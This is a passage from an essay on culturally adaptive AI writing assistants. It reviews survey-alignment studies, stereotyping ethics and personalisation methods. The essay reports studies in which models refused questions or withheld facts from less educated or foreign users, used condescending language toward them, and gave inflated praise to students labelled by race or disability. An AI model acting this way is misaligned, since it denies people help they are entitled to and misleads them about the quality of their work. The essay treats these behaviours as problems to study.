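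The test covered 80 other people per country and 31 questions. Each prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Alignment measures how closely the model's answers match that person's, with partial credit for near misses. Diversity measures how much answers differ between people from different countries, with 0 meaning identical answers.

| Model | Diversity before training | After training | After training without the US and Australia |
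|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Survey respondents | 37.9 | | |

Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity fell below 11. Before training, the models chose between two and three different answers per question on average, compared with 3.6 for people. After training, most chose little more than one. Zhang and colleagues call this cultural flattening.

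Part of the drop arises because Zhang and colleagues set the models to give the single most probable answer every time. If a model has learned that 55% of Nigerians and 60% of Uruguayans agree with a statement, it will answer "agree" for everyone in both countries. Its diversity on that question will be zero, although its estimates for the two countries are different and could be exactly right. Drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities could have shown whether training had removed the variety or only hidden it.

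The human figure of 37.9 also compares individuals from different countries, so it includes both the differences between countries and the disagreement between any two people, even neighbours. A model that correctly predicted every country's typical answer would still produce a much lower figure.

This explanation can't account for some of the larger failures. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" for everyone. Only 26.9% of respondents had chosen that option, so the models would have been right more often by answering "Trust somewhat" every time. Training on all 14 countries improved alignment with each model's worst-matched Nigerian group in three models and reduced it in three. Training without the United States and Australia reduced it in all six,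 which is surprising because removing Western data might be expected to help.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. They suspect that fine-tuning concentrates cultural knowledge in a small part of the network, but they do not claim to have proved a cause.

These results apply to norm modules only by analogy. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it affects every conversation, whereas a table of directives leaves the model unchanged. The figures from before fine-tuning are more relevant to a system that adds a profile to the prompt. They show that the models' answers varied less than people's even without any cultural training, though these figures, too, depend on how the answers were collected.

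### Naming a country in the prompt

A country is the crudest group profile. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models Hofstede's current questionnaire with the instruction "You are an average person from France answering a survey question", or the equivalent for China, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. A control prompt named no country. They collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and prompt and converted them into scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. They added up the differences from his published scores, so a lower total means a closer match.

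When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. Naming a country brought seven of the eight closer to their targets overall. According to the paper, the effect ranged from a 32.5% improvement for Mistral Large to a 27.3% worsening for Llama 3.1. These percentages are the change divided by the distance after prompting. It is more usual to divide by the starting distance, as the paper itself does when it compares countries. That gives a 24.5% improvement for Mistral Large and a 37.6% worsening for Llama 3.1. On this basis, GPT-5 improved by 14.3%, Claude Opus 4 by 11.3% and GPT-4.1 by 3.6%.

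The results also depended on the country. They improved most for India, by 22.3%, but got 3.5% worse for Iran and 13.6% worse for France. When they were supposed to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American ones than to French ones.

A simple comparison puts these changes in perspective. Imagine a program that ignores the country and reports 50 on every dimension. Its distance from each country follows directly from Hofstede's scores:

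| Country | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Distance if every score is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 128 | 112 | 109 |
| India | 159 | 124 | 70 |
| Iran | 141 | 146 | 79 |
| Japan | 209 | 169 | 141 |
| China | 210 | 173 | 160 |
| France | 164 | 186 | 98 |

The program, which uses no language model and no knowledge of the world, beats the average model for all six countries. Its total over the six is 657, lower than the best model's total, GPT-4's 668. By this measure, a developer who wanted Hofstede's scores would have come closer with the program than with any of the eight models.

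Nobody has published the constants behind the original country scores, though (such as C in the formula for power distance). Asseri and Asseri (2026) point out in *Calibrated to Whom?* that the distance between a model's score and a country's published score therefore has no definite value. The questionnaire's manual also includes a warning against comparing new scores with the published ones.

Llama 3.1 scored 66.6 on power distance with no country named and 54.6 when prompted to answer as a French person. France's published score is 68, so the prompt seems to have moved the model from 1.4 points away to 13.4 points away. If the constant added to each score had been 20 points higher, the same answers would have produced 86.6 and 74.6, and the prompt would have moved the model from 18.6 points away to 6.6. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the prompt brought the model closer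 to France's score.

The constants may also help explain why two papers by the same researchers report different distances. In their earlier comparison of the United States and China, Luther and Brown found DeepSeek-V3 68.5 points from the United States and GPT-5 76.75 points away. In the larger study the distances are 97.9 and 87.1, so GPT-5 is the closer model. The number of simulated respondents also differed between the papers.

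Comparing two of a model's own profiles avoids the problem, because the constant cancels out. On power distance, Hofstede's scores put all five of the other countries above the United States. The published results allow a count of how many of the eight models did the same:

| Country | Published score minus the US score | Models that put the country above the US |
|---|---|---|
| China | 40 | 7 |
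| India | 37 | 7 |
| France | 28 | 2 |
| Iran | 18 | 7 |
| Japan | 14 | 6 |

The models usually got the direction of the gap right for the four Asian countries and wrong for France. They seem to rely more on a generalization that Western countries are egalitarian and others are not than on knowledge of Hofstede's data. The sizes of the gaps were also unreliable. For example, GPT-5 put India 84 points above the United States, more than twice the published gap.

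This finding applies to any norm module that gives the language model only the name of a country. France's score of 68 counts as high by DyCAC's cut-offs, so a module that used a table of scores would have an assistant in Paris phrase requests as suggestions. Six of these eight models would have produced the opposite result from the word "France" alone. Two modules said to be based on the same theory could therefore treat the same user in opposite ways.

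Asseri and Asseri used comparisons of this kind to test JEV, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They described 12 Saudi and 12 American characters matched by age and gender, then compared the difference between JEV's answers for the two sets with the difference between Hofstede's scores for the two countries. In English, JEV covered 87% of the published difference in the right direction but also strayed well to the side, like someone who sets out for a house 100 metres to the north and stops 87 metres north and 61 metres to one side.

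Most of the drift came from long-term orientation. Saudi Arabia's published score is 10 points above the American one, but JEV's Saudi characters scored 33 points below its American ones. In Arabic, JEV covered only 62% of the difference, so a user who switched to Arabic could get a weaker national adjustment. A character's age changed the answers about as much as nationality did.

### When the format matters more than the country

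Researchers need to know that a model's answers are stable before they attribute a culture to it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models and varied the format in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' own answers have a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. Researchers could therefore conclude that a prompt had made a model more Japanese when only the layout of the options had changed.

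They also had the models compare pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural style, such as an individualist and a collectivist version. Asking the models for reasons before the rating shifted their preferences on long-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Preferences on power distance were much steadier, shifting by no more than about 0.11 under any of the four changes they tried.

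When Khan and colleagues prompted the models to answer as people from 15 countries, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. An automatic search for better prompts reduced that ratio to 1.94. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages, since a real person from France would also be further from the French average than Germany's average is. The improvement from better prompts also shows that much of a failure to adapt can come from the wording of the prompt.

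Newer models still show this sensitivity. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that moving a person's party affiliation to the top of the profile and writing the prompt like a formal survey record raised agreement with people's real answers on one question by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash. Perfect agreement on this measure is 1. Such changes can make the overall distribution of answers less realistic even as they improve the match with individuals. A developer has to decide which of the two a module needs, and a writing assistant needs the match with individuals.

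Changing the type of question can reverse a finding. In the questionnaire studies, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave answers close to those of the United States. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) had models agree or disagree with 281 statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model differed from two American models in the same direction as Chinese people differ from Americans on all six dimensions. But the comparison used only statements on which the two pairs of models disagreed, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be across all the statements, and the questionnaire studies tested different DeepSeek models.

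If a developer changes a directive in a norm module and the system's cultural score improves, the improvement means little unless it persists across a few rewordings of the test.

### Newer models, and advice instead of answers

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. The newest model in *Alignment by Stereotyping* was GPT-5.1. The fine-tuned models all had nine billion parameters or fewer, and the work on answer formats used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues included GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applied country prompts to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the studies covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in autumn 2026. Those models may guess better from a profile, but they would still be guessing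 about the group.

A norm module's output is closer to advice than to survey answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas ending in "What should I do?", with users from ten countries, and had language models score how individualist the advice was. It used the World Values Survey as its benchmark, in which Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. Hofstede's original individualism scores are 46 for Japan and 91 for the United States, so a model that urged a user in Osaka to put family first would be adapting well by Hofstede's scores but badly by the survey's.

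## When adapting to a person's group wrongs the person

Suppose the statistics are right and most people in Bangladesh who use a writing assistant prefer mild criticism. A user in Dhaka uploads a sales forecast that counts the March orders twice. Because the account lists Bangladesh, which scores high on power distance, the assistant replies, "This is a thoughtful forecast. You might perhaps take another look at March." A user in Vienna uploads the same forecast, and the assistant replies, "You counted the March orders twice, so the total is too high."

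In practice the guess about the user may be worse than this, since some of the models Zhong and colleagues tested exaggerated differences between groups. But even with perfect statistics, the user in Dhaka might have a complaint against the people who wrote the rule. Philosophers who study stereotyping disagree about what that complaint would be.

### Praise in place of criticism

The two replies are invented, but language models have treated students in a similar way. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They gave each model the same essay with a plain prompt and with prompts that added one sentence describing the student, for example by race. Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts.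 The models used "great" and "powerful" more often for Black students than for white students, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often.

The twenty words most typical of the feedback to Black students made up 1.0% of the words counted when the prompt gave no label, and 2.9% when it described the student as Black. Tan and colleagues chose these words because they were more common in that feedback, which explains some of the rise, so the words themselves are better evidence than the percentages. The models, which included GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, are now old. Names alone also had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

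Tan and colleagues cite research in which human teachers did something similar, overpraising minority students and holding back criticism for fear of seeming racist. In *Oppressive Praise*, the philosopher Jules Holroyd explores how apparently positive judgements can reinforce oppression (Blog of the APA, *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, 2026). The softened reply may therefore be unacceptable even if it is well meant.

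### Using all the evidence

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) describes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's view that you treat someone as an individual if and only if you treat them in light of all the relevant information you could reasonably get, including statistics.

On this view, a softened reply may be acceptable when the user in Dhaka first opens an account and the system has only the country to go on. It is no longer acceptable once the system has stored forty brisk messages that are evidence against softening. A hard rule fails this standard by design because it applies regardless of those messages, whereas a soft signal can meet the standard because the messages can outweigh it. A system that ignored the country entirely could also fail if the country were relevant.

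One of Beeghly's two objections is that people with access to little information can still do wrong. She imagines a man on a bus, raised in a sect that kept outside information from him, who sees gay rights protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. He has used all the information available to him, yet he has wronged them. If the standard is to use all available information, a software developer could similarly meet it more easily by storing less about each user.

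Her other objection is that the definition doesn't explain why failing to treat someone as an individual matters. Someone who misjudges a cup by ignoring available evidence has failed to treat the cup as an individual but has wronged nobody. An explanation of the wrong has to include something about people that isn't true of cups.

### Choices that define a person

For the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, the missing element is autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives through their choices. His account has two conditions:

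- The character condition requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used that capacity, where the evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- The agency condition requires that predictions about a person's choices leave room for the person to choose differently.

Suppose the user in Dhaka has written in the assistant's settings, "I am training as an auditor. Tell me what is wrong first." The user has made a choice about what kind of professional to become, and a reply that ignores it violates the character condition even if nearly everyone else in Bangladesh prefers mild criticism. The forty brisk messages are weaker evidence of a choice, since the user may have been in a hurry. A developer can assume that people in Bangladesh usually prefer mild criticism without violating the agency condition, but assuming that they are incapable of taking any other kind does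 violate it.

Eidelson doesn't object to group-based inferences as such, and argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that ignoring a person's group can also mean failing to see the individual. If racial bias distorts some of the evidence in college applications, an admissions officer who disregards race will misread the applicants. An assistant might likewise mistake the stiff English of someone writing in a second language for a lack of confidence.

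Munch and Knudsen reply in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* that locking someone up disregards their autonomy without necessarily disregarding their individuality. They propose asking whether a statistic tracks people's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind their actions. A father in an emergency room who grabs the first person in a white coat makes a sound inference, because being a doctor explains both the coat and the readiness to help. A college official who rejects an applicant because his name suggests a group with a higher crime rate has no such explanation linking the name to crime.

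The country score looks closer to the second case. Living in Bangladesh doesn't by itself explain why this user would want an arithmetic error played down. A developer would need evidence connecting the two, for instance that people who learned to write reports in similar offices take a direct correction as an insult.

### More than one kind of wrong

Beeghly doubts that either account works as a general theory. Judging people by their group membership is often harmless, as when a lost child in a supermarket looks for someone in uniform. She concludes that the complaint "you didn't treat me as an individual" applies only to some wrongful stereotyping, and even then depends on a deeper objection, such as disrespect.

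In *Erin Beeghly's "What's Wrong with Stereotyping?"*, a later work, Beeghly (2025) describes wrongful stereotyping as a cluster of wrongs that tend to occur together. In *Book Review*, Puddifoot (2026) lists the wrongs the book examines, including prejudice, harm, disrespect and damage to equality and freedom.

This approach can identify a problem even on the user's first day, when the system has no evidence except the country. The user in Dhaka may send the manager a wrong total, which is a harm. The treatment is also unequal, because the user in Vienna got a usable correction for the same work. If the rule rests on the idea that people in Bangladesh are too fragile for plain speech, it is also disrespectful. Most of these objections would disappear if the assistant said gently but clearly that the forecast counts March twice.

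Puddifoot objects that a list of possible wrongs can't settle disputes. If a developer sincerely considers the soft wording respectful but the user finds it condescending, the list doesn't determine who is right. This is a serious weakness in a theory but a smaller one in a design review, where a list of things to check is useful even if people disagree about some of them.

### From what people report to what they should do

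Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that a statement about what is the case doesn't, by itself, imply anything about what ought to be. To get from Bangladesh's score of 80 to the softened reply, a developer needs several further claims:

1. People in Bangladesh approve of unequal power and don't merely put up with it.
2. Their approval extends to the wording of criticism.
3. They expect one another to soften criticism and object when someone doesn't.
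4. This expectation binds the particular user, and it covers comments from software as well as from people.

The survey doesn't establish any of these. The first is especially doubtful because, in Hofstede's current questionnaire, a country's power distance score rises when people report that subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss. Someone who gives that answer may be complaining, so a rule that treats it as a preference for deference could make the AI follow a norm the person objects to.

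Everyday language makes it easy to turn a description of a group into a demand on its members. Beeghly points out that a general statement about a group can describe what most members do, what normal members do, or what "real" or "good" members do. "Bangladeshis respect their superiors" could be a statistical claim or a demand. A developer who rewrites it as "Show respect for hierarchy" keeps only the demand.

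Sometimes a common practice creates a reason to follow it. If everyone in an office addresses clients with the respectful *apni*, the familiar *tumi* may offend, whatever the writer thinks about hierarchy. But the reason comes from a wish not to offend and evidence about what offends these clients. A stronger reason, such as the need to correct a wrong total, can outweigh it.

### Whose side a deferential rule takes

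Suppose the user in Dhaka wants to complain to head office that the manager makes staff work unpaid on Saturdays. Under DyCAC's directive to respect hierarchy and preserve face, the assistant might ask "whether the Saturday arrangements could perhaps be reviewed at a convenient time." Head office can easily ignore that sentence. The same rule would soften the manager's letters too, but it would still favour the manager, who benefits from the existing arrangement and doesn't need a forceful letter to keep it.

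The user who complains is as Bangladeshi as the manager. Eidelson, drawing on the legal scholar Richard Fallon, notes that society shapes people's values but people can still criticise and revise them. A national average includes people who dissent, but a rule based on that average treats them as if they agreed with the majority.

Organised groups can dissent as well. Munch and Knudsen describe a conservative union of Black students whose website opposes a university's new diversity policy. The dean reads the website but still opens a meeting by assuming that "a group like yours" will welcome the policy. The dean has disregarded a position the union adopted as a group, which is a different mistake from overlooking one student's opinion. A norm module would make the same mistake if it softened the letters of a trade union in Dhaka whose members had voted to confront employers.

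An assistant that softened complaints across a whole country might also make people seem more deferential than they are. Employers would read fewer blunt letters, and models trained on those letters would reproduce mildness as the norm. This risk is conjectural, but a single cautious editor wouldn't pose it.

Caution can still help a dissenter. The user may need the job, and a colleague who knew the office might advise against a blunt letter. An assistant could explain the risk and offer both a mild and a forceful version. The user could then benefit from what the assistant knows about local hierarchy without having to submit to it.

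### The case for adapting

The assistant would still follow norms without the norm module. Even "You counted the March orders twice" follows a convention that suits people who regard plain correction as helpful. Dai and colleagues make this point in defence of DyCAC, warning that models that ignore culture may produce fluent but "socially misaligned" replies. Luther and Brown found that a model's default answers are often closest to American ones.

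The default affects facts as well as manners. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. People who asked in English about a country's history or public figures were more likely to get an account based on English descriptions than on local ones.

A default also makes more work for some users than for others. If the built-in tone suits the user in Vienna but not the user in Dhaka, the user in Dhaka has to explain local customs to get an equally suitable reply. *The Indignities of Color Blindness* makes a related argument about American law, that officials treat racial identity as inferior to other identities if they may consider everything in an applicant's background except race. An assistant that remembered a user's job and hobbies but refused to consider their customs would invite the same objection.

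Some users do want this recognition. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) reports how people reacted to AI companions designed with a racial identity. Participants disagreed about stereotypes, and some had mixed views. One disliked a chatbot for "not trying to be culturally aligned at all" and wanted a balance. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), a review, says chatbots must be culturally adapted to be effective, because users quickly abandon those that are merely translated. People who need support could therefore go without it if the default chatbot feels awkward to them.

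*Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human cognition, and a human editor in Vienna would also make assumptions about a colleague in Dhaka. But the editor can notice a puzzled reply and revise those assumptions, while a hard rule applies the same assumption to every user in the country.

These arguments show that a system without a norm module is not automatically fair, but they give much less support to using a table of country scores. Two of the successful examples in the African review drew on knowledge that a power distance score does not contain: a Thai chatbot for elderly people used Buddhist principles and traditional idioms, and Quechua-speaking adolescents helped to design a Peruvian project.

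Attempts to adapt can also help one group more than another. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (2025), 605 people from the United States and Latin America talked with chatbots, some of which were meant to be culturally aligned. Intercultural empathy rose among the Americans but not among the Latin Americans.

### Asking when culture matters

Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, accepts that AI systems flatten cultural differences but thinks researchers start from the wrong question. The title refers to softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw scores for possible next words into probabilities:

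pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of word i and pᵢ its probability. If a widespread expression scores 2 and a local one scores 1, and there are no others, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Mwesigwa uses the function as a metaphor for systems that favour frequent expressions and suppress rarer ones, so that people confuse what is probable with what is appropriate. The metaphor is a little unfair to the function, which leaves the local expression a 27% chance. The expression vanishes only if the system always picks the likeliest option, or if the training data contained too little of it to begin with.

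Researchers who begin by asking "what is culture?" need a measurable definition, and many adopt Hofstede's dimensions or the World Values Survey. Mwesigwa argues that fixing any such definition in a dataset risks stereotyping the people it covers. The better starting question is "when is culture?", which directs attention to the relationships and situations in which a custom has meaning.

Mwesigwa writes about evaluating AI systems, but the question applies equally well to a norm module. A module designed to answer "What is Bangladeshi culture?" produces a score of 80 and one tone for everything, while one designed to answer "When does hierarchy matter here?" produces different answers for different tasks. Hierarchy probably matters when the user writes to the manager, but it matters much less when software checks a spreadsheet that nobody else will see.

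Mwesigwa accepts that people have a great deal in common, following the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who held that people from different cultures could not communicate without some universals, including a due concern for others. People in Vienna and Dhaka would both recognise that sparing the user the embarrassment of a wrong total shows such concern, even if they would word the correction differently.

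The proposal's weakness is that Mwesigwa offers no procedure for answering the new question. A developer could respond with a longer table that lists situations as well as countries. This would account for context, but the entries would still be guesses about groups.

### Tone, advice and missing facts

How serious a wrong guess is depends partly on what it changes. Leaving out a fact can harm the user far more than adding an unwanted "perhaps". Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found differences of the more serious kind. They put short biographies of invented or anonymised users before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, and tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B.

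On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when the prompt contained no biography. It withheld answers on topics such as nuclear power and female health from less educated Iranian or Russian users. Of the responses to less educated users that Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked for condescending or mocking language, 43.7% contained it.

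Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences, although Claude did worse for Iranians. The biographies were often caricatures, and companies have since replaced these models. But nobody had told the models to withhold anything, so a developer who adds a profile to adjust the tone can't assume that only the tone will change.

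Harm also depends on whether the user can see the profile and change it. The user in Dhaka normally sees only one reply, so they cannot know that someone in Vienna got a clearer one.

| What the profile changes | Reply to the user in Dhaka | If the user can see and change the profile | If the user can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | States the error with an apology | A small annoyance, soon fixed | The annoyance returns with every draft |
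| Advice | Suggests waiting for the manager to notice the error | The user can ask what others would hear | The user may take it for the best advice available |
| Information | Praises the forecast and leaves out the error | The user can ask for the full criticism | The user sends a wrong total |

A developer can keep the first kind of change from becoming the third by having the system list the errors before it sees the profile, then checking that the softened reply mentions every error on the list.

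Researchers who build or test such systems tend to recommend user control. Shen and colleagues warn against hard-coding "typical personalities" for cultures and want users to keep explicit control over interaction style. They also recommend treating culture as probabilistic, which their own system doesn't fully do. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's manner affects people, found tentative differences between men and women but rejected assigning a style by gender. It recommends basing personalisation on preferences rather than demographics and letting users override it.

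If that control has only a "country" field, the user in Dhaka has to pretend to be Austrian to get frank criticism. A setting for frankness avoids this, and a note such as "Softer tone chosen because your account lists Bangladesh" would show the user what to correct. But people whom the system profiles wrongly still have to correct it, and defenders of adaptation object to the same unequal burden in a Western default.

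A setting is also useless if the model doesn't follow it. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), participants designed their own chatbots, and one told the chatbot to speak freely because "I just want to hear the truth." Many wanted a companion with opinions rather than an official, polite and neutral one, but their attempts to create one failed.

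## Learning from the person

A user who wants frank drafts can change a setting, but an assistant can also learn this preference from what the user writes and edits. It can start with the country average as a guess and let evidence about the user gradually override it.

### Weighing the group against the person

Suppose an assistant rates the directness of messages from 0 to 100. In this invented example, users in Bangladesh prefer a directness of 30 on average, but the messages that the user in Dhaka has written average 80. A standard statistical formula combines the two:

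estimate = w × personal mean + (1 − w) × group mean

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

where n is the number of observations, here messages. τ² is the variance between persons in the group, or how much people's usual directness differs. σ² is the noise in one observation, or how much a single message varies around its writer's usual level.

If τ is 20 and σ is 25, then τ² is 400 and σ² is 625. After one message, w is 400 / 1,025, or 0.39, and the estimate is 0.39 × 80 + 0.61 × 30, or about 50. After four messages, w is 1,600 / 2,225, or 0.72, and the estimate is about 66. Under a hard rule based on the country, the estimate would stay at 30 no matter how many messages the user wrote.

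The formula also gives the typical size of the error, provided that the group mean and both variances are correct:

| Messages | w | Estimate | Error using only the group mean | Error using only the person's messages | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 66 | 20 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 78 | 20 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

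One message is a worse guide to a person than the group mean, because anyone might write a single brisk message. Two messages are already a better guide, and after forty the group mean makes almost no difference to the estimate. DyCAC instead blends its two estimates with a fixed weight.

Most of the benefit of a starting guess comes from having any sensible one, so an assistant could start from the average for users everywhere instead of the country average. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, its typical error after one message would be 16.1 with the global average and 15.6 with the country average.

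Marketing researchers use the same method to estimate what individual shoppers want. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains that each shopper's choices also update the estimate for the population. If users in Dhaka kept making their drafts more direct, the starting guess of 30 would rise for the next user.

### Where the estimate fails

Assigning a person to the wrong group causes the least lasting error. If the Norwegian engineer in Dhaka belongs to a group with a mean of 70, the starting guess is 40 points too low. That error still lowers the estimate by 24 points after one message, 11 after four and less than 2 after forty.

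Biased observations are a worse problem, because collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. The forty messages may all be to a manager who insists on brevity, or the user may accept apologetic drafts because editing them takes time. The estimate then settles on the wrong value, and w still rises towards 1, as it would with unbiased observations.

The formula also goes wrong if the developer understates the variation within the group. With a τ of 5 instead of 20, the estimate is only 37 after four messages and only 61 after forty. A developer who takes the figures from language models is likely to make this mistake. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, observe that existing methods overlook differences within groups. When they had models generate several perspectives for each demographic group, the estimated spread of opinion was 8% to 26% closer to the real spread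 than with an earlier method.

Consulting more models may not help. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proves that if several models share a bias, averaging their guesses removes their random differences but leaves the bias. The average becomes "confidently wrong", and a system that relied on it would give too little weight to evidence from the person.

Finally, the dimension may not describe the person. Someone whose directness is 100 with trainees and 60 with the manager averages 80, a level they never use. More messages would make this average more precise but not useful, so the assistant would need a separate estimate for each relationship.

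Evidence about a person also has to be relevant to the question. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine small models could predict the opinions of 5,775 users of a debating site. Guessing would score about 50 on the study's measure.

| Information about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
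| Earlier opinions, about 16 per person | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Overall, earlier opinions were barely more useful than demographics. They helped much more on cars and travel, but not on politics. This is weaker support for personal evidence than one might expect from the formula, but the opinions covered topics as different as God and chess. A user's edits to a draft are much closer to what a writing assistant has to predict.

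The uneven effects of dialogues in *Alignment by Stereotyping* suggest that a language model given a profile and some messages won't necessarily weigh them as the formula does.

### Asking for a missing fact

Even a perfect estimate of someone's preferred tone leaves out facts about the situation. Suppose a client asks the user in Dhaka when the report will arrive. If the client already knows about the delay, the reply only has to confirm delivery on Friday. If not, it should explain the delay and apologise. An AI can't tell which reply is right from the user's country or past messages.

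Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, present a system for such cases that refuses to infer the right reply from a cultural label. It has two parts, both fine-tuned from the model Qwen3-8B:

- The Context Reader lists the facts that matter for the reply and marks each as observed, inferred or unknown.
- The Gap Policy decides whether to go ahead or ask a question. It asks at most one, and only if the answer could materially change the reply.

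The system can ask the user about facts, the audience, permission, the channel, urgency, the recipient's goal or the language of the reply. A separate model then writes the reply, using the user's answer if there is one. Zhong and Hachisuka taught the system when to ask by training it on pairs of invented situations that were identical except that one left out a decisive fact.

The study compared PragAlign with the same writing model on its own ("Direct") and with the same model given a generic instruction to consider relationship, channel and tone ("Rule"). Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers each read the three replies in their own language and ranked them for each of ten situations.

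| Version | Chinese: average rank | Chinese: ranked best | Japanese: average rank | Japanese: ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 16% | 1.87 | 30% |
| Rule | 2.08 | 33% | 2.17 | 30% |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 51% | 1.97 | 40% |

PragAlign was significantly better than both alternatives in Chinese, and eight of the nine participants gave it the best average rank. In Japanese, the differences were not significant, and none of the three participants ranked it best on average. When Chinese participants ranked PragAlign last, they often found the reply too long or detailed.

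The Chinese result is encouraging, but whenever PragAlign asked a question, its writing model received an answer that the other two versions didn't have. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra information, and a version that always asked one question might have done as well. None of the versions used country scores, so the study doesn't show that refusing cultural labels improves replies. Participants judged only the finished replies, so the study doesn't measure the burden of answering questions either.

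### When a question is worth asking

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule for weighing that burden. An assistant should ask only if this is positive:

net value = expected value after the answer − value of acting now − c

where c is the cost of asking. Suppose the right reply to the client is worth 10 points and the wrong one 2, and the assistant is 70% sure that the client knows about the delay. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6. A truthful answer would raise the value to 10, a gain of 2.4, so a question that costs 1 point is worthwhile. If the assistant is 95% sure, acting now is worth 9.6 and the gain of 0.4 doesn't justify the question.

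Systems that reason this way can ask far fewer questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that asked a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, and satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better in household planning tasks. The paper also found that acting first can be more efficient when the user can easily correct the result. This often applies to tone, because deleting an apology may take less effort than answering a question about apologies, but it doesn't apply to a message the assistant sends on its own.

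The number of questions is a poor measure of how much they burden a person. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. A score for how useful the questions were matched their view of which conversation was more tiring 74% of the time, while the length of the questions matched it 57% of the time, little better than chance.

Questions can also make people less careful. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) felt better understood when the model asked clarifying questions, but spent less time checking its answers and were more willing to use them unchanged. They were also more likely to leave in mistakes about the things the model had asked about. A user who has just told the assistant that the client doesn't know about the delay may not notice that the draft doesn't explain it. An unedited draft is therefore weak evidence that the user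 liked it.

### A robot that starts from cultural defaults

Group averages can also help a system decide what to ask. CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, used them this way in robots for older people. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018), Bruno, Chong and colleagues proposed starting with national information such as Hofstede's dimensions, adding details about the person's cultural group, and then revising these assumptions for each individual.

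In one scripted example, a robot talks with Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. The robot's general knowledge includes the claim that her culture respects hierarchy, but it asks whether she would like to be called Kyria Maria instead of acting on that claim. She says yes. In another script, however, the robot avoids asking a Japanese woman direct questions. A cultural default about questions can limit how the robot learns that the default is wrong.

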